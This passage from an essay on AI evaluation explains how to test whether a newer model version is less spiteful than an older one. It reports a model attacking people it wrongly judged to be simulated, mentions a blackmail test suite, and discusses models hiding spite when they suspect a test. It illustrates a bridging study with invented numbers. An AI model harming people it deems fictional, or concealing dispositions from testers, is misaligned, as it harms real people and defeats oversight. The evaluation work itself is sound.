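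A model may also behave badly because it believes the people it harms aren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. For spite, this means counting a cruel choice even if the model calls the victim fictional, and recording such remarks so that they can be compared between the two versions.

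### Making a test harder to recognize

Testing a model in fifty unrelated situations where it could take revenge would be better than testing it in fifty versions of one, because the model would be less likely to recognize the tests. In the Haiku 4.5 system card that Willison quoted, Anthropic noted that its blackmail suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. It therefore expected that the model had recognized the tests even when the model didn't mention them.

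Conversations from real use are the most realistic test material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes testing a candidate model before its release on past conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

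The method suits comparisons between versions because an older model has already answered the same users. To measure spite, testers could select conversations in which a user insulted the model or asked for help in a quarrel. But few ordinary conversations let a model accept a loss in order to hurt someone, so testers would still have to invent most of the scenarios that distinguish spite from self-interest.

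### A bridging study

When an exam board replaces an exam, it can have some students take both versions to learn how the scores correspond. A bridging study does something similar for two models, by giving them the same tests under the same conditions and adding checks for each alternative explanation. Here is one for spite, with invented numbers:

1. **Same conditions.** The old and new versions run during the same week, with the same system prompt, tools and token budget. Each runs once with reasoning on and once with it off.
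2. **Three sets of questions.** Both versions answer 500 published questions from a money-burning game, 500 fresh ones in the same format, and 500 realistic scenarios. In every case, the target has done nothing wrong, everyone starts with the same resources, and there is no later round.
3. **Comprehension checks.** After choosing, the model says what each side would have received under each option. In some extra trials, paying harms nobody.
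4. **No judge.** A program records whether the model took the harmful action.
5. **Planted spite.** The developer fine-tunes a copy of each version on the same spiteful examples, none of which resembles the test. If the test works, both copies should score high.
6. **Null tests.** Each unchanged version answers everything twice.

In one realistic scenario, the model handles purchasing for a small company, and a supplier asks it for a routine reference. The model can send the reference, and it can also file an unfounded complaint, which would cost its own company a $50 fee and get the supplier suspended for a month. Nobody has asked for a complaint, and the company gains nothing from one.

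Suppose the old version takes the harmful action in 12% of questions of each kind, and its planted copy does so in 45% of the realistic scenarios. The new version might produce any of these results:

| | Published questions | Fresh questions | Realistic scenarios | Planted copy, realistic scenarios | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3% | 3% | 44% | Less spite |
| B | 3% | 12% | 12% | 44% | It knows the published questions |
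| C | 3% | 3% | 12% | 44% | It recognizes this kind of game |
| D | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5% | The test may no longer detect spite |

A developer who used only the published questions would see the same fall from 12% to 3% every time and report that spite had dropped by three-quarters.

Familiarity with the published questions can't explain result A, because the questions were fresh, and neither can a change of settings, because the conditions were matched. The planted copy shows that the test can still detect spite in a model this capable.

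Results B and C suggest that the disposition persisted, but not that it stayed exactly the same. If both versions have a rate of 12% on 500 independent scenarios each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Showing that scores fell more in games than in realistic scenarios takes more data than showing a fall in either. With rates near 12%, the study would reliably detect a change of about 6 points between versions, but a difference between two such changes would have to be at least about 8 points to be detected as reliably.

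Result D could mean that the new version recognizes even the realistic scenarios as tests, or that the spiteful training didn't work on it. An internal reading would help distinguish the two. If the new version's planted copy has moved as far toward spite as the old version's did, measured on each model's own scale, the training probably worked and the test has failed.

The comprehension checks can overturn any of these readings. Suppose the old version also paid in 9% of the trials where paying harmed nobody. Then only about 3 of its 12 percentage points could reflect a wish to hurt anyone, and result A would show that the new version understood the rules better but was about as spiteful as the old one.

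Result A could also mean that the new version hides its spite when it suspects a test. Catching the ordinary planted copy doesn't rule this out, because that copy is spiteful whether or not it suspects a test. For a stricter check, the developer could train another copy to be spiteful only when it sees no sign of a test, much as Hua and colleagues trained their model. If this copy also scores about 44% in the realistic scenarios, they are convincing enough for result A to count as strong evidence. If it scores 3%, the new version's 3% is very weak evidence, because a model that hides its spite can get the same score.

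The developer could then suppress the activations linked to the new version's suspicion that it is being tested, and run the scenarios again. A rise from 3% to 12% would suggest that the old disposition was still there and that the model had shown it less because it suspected a test. Changing activations can also disrupt behavior in general, so the developer should repeat the run with a random change of the same size and check that the rate stays near 3%.
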